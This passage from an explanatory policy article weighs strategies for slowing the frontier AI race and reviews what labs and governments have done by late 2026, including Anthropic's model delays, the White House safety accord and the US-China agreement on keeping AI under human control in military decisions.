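| Sharing discoveries | If the gap is the right size | Passes under the same condition | Can be imperfect | Passes |
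| Paid matchmaker | If the danger is moderate | Passes if labs expect further deals | Depends on telling safety research from other research | Passes if labs trust its judgement |

Restraint with resilience comes closest to passing all four tests, largely because it requires the least. The strategies that would slow the race most, pacing and a moratorium, depend on checks that are only partly in place. The strategies could also be combined. For example, sharing discoveries might give China the compensation that matched pacing lacks, although Amodei's plan includes tighter limits on what China can get.

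### What have the parties done?

A party can withdraw an endorsement without penalty, and can stop a unilateral action whenever it likes. A commitment is binding only if someone can penalise the party for breaking it. Up to December 2026, the parties mostly issued endorsements or took unilateral actions.

Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call in September, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither fully endorsed his plan. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", while Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, publicly matching another company's pledge. The labs have let evaluators in, but thezvi writes that they haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying.

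Anthropic has acted alone in several ways. It says it held back its Mythos model from February to June, giving up part of its several-month lead. It then delayed the training of its next model, stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and adopted the 14-day rule. Freedom Bunker adds that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January.

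Outsiders have a little evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same post notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases give no sign that Google followed Anthropic's example, but they don't prove that it ignored the call to slow down, since it must have begun work on them earlier.

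Anthropic has acted more cautiously even as its promises have become less useful to its rivals. According to thezvi, the company's current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. A later pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too. Promising to slow down if others do is a recommended strategy in the theory of repeated games because it gives the others a reason to join, though Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge as one it would never have to keep. If Anthropic delays regardless of what its rivals do, it shows good faith but doesn't give them that reason to slow down.

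The White House accord of 29 September doesn't address the speed of AI development. Each company agreed to hire auditors, set up board committees, monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check those controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it isn't a new law and doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss pacing if the government granted the exemption from competition law that Amodei wants. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes the accord as stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

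Trump's own position is less clear. He has said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying in November that both he and China's president, Xi Jinping, want regulations. An adviser could probably persuade him to accept a safety measure more easily than a limit on how fast AI is developed.

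Xi urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. By 11 November, the plan for the dialogue also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help the two governments agree on how dangerous a model is, which several of the strategies above require.

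When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Both sides have good reason to fear an accidental war, so the agreement probably passes the gain test. But neither can easily tell whether a person or a machine made the other's decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations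 unless there are clear limits.

Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI. The Commerce Department issued its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met. Unlike the accord and the Shenzhen agreement, the restrictions have legal force, but they are meant to slow only China.
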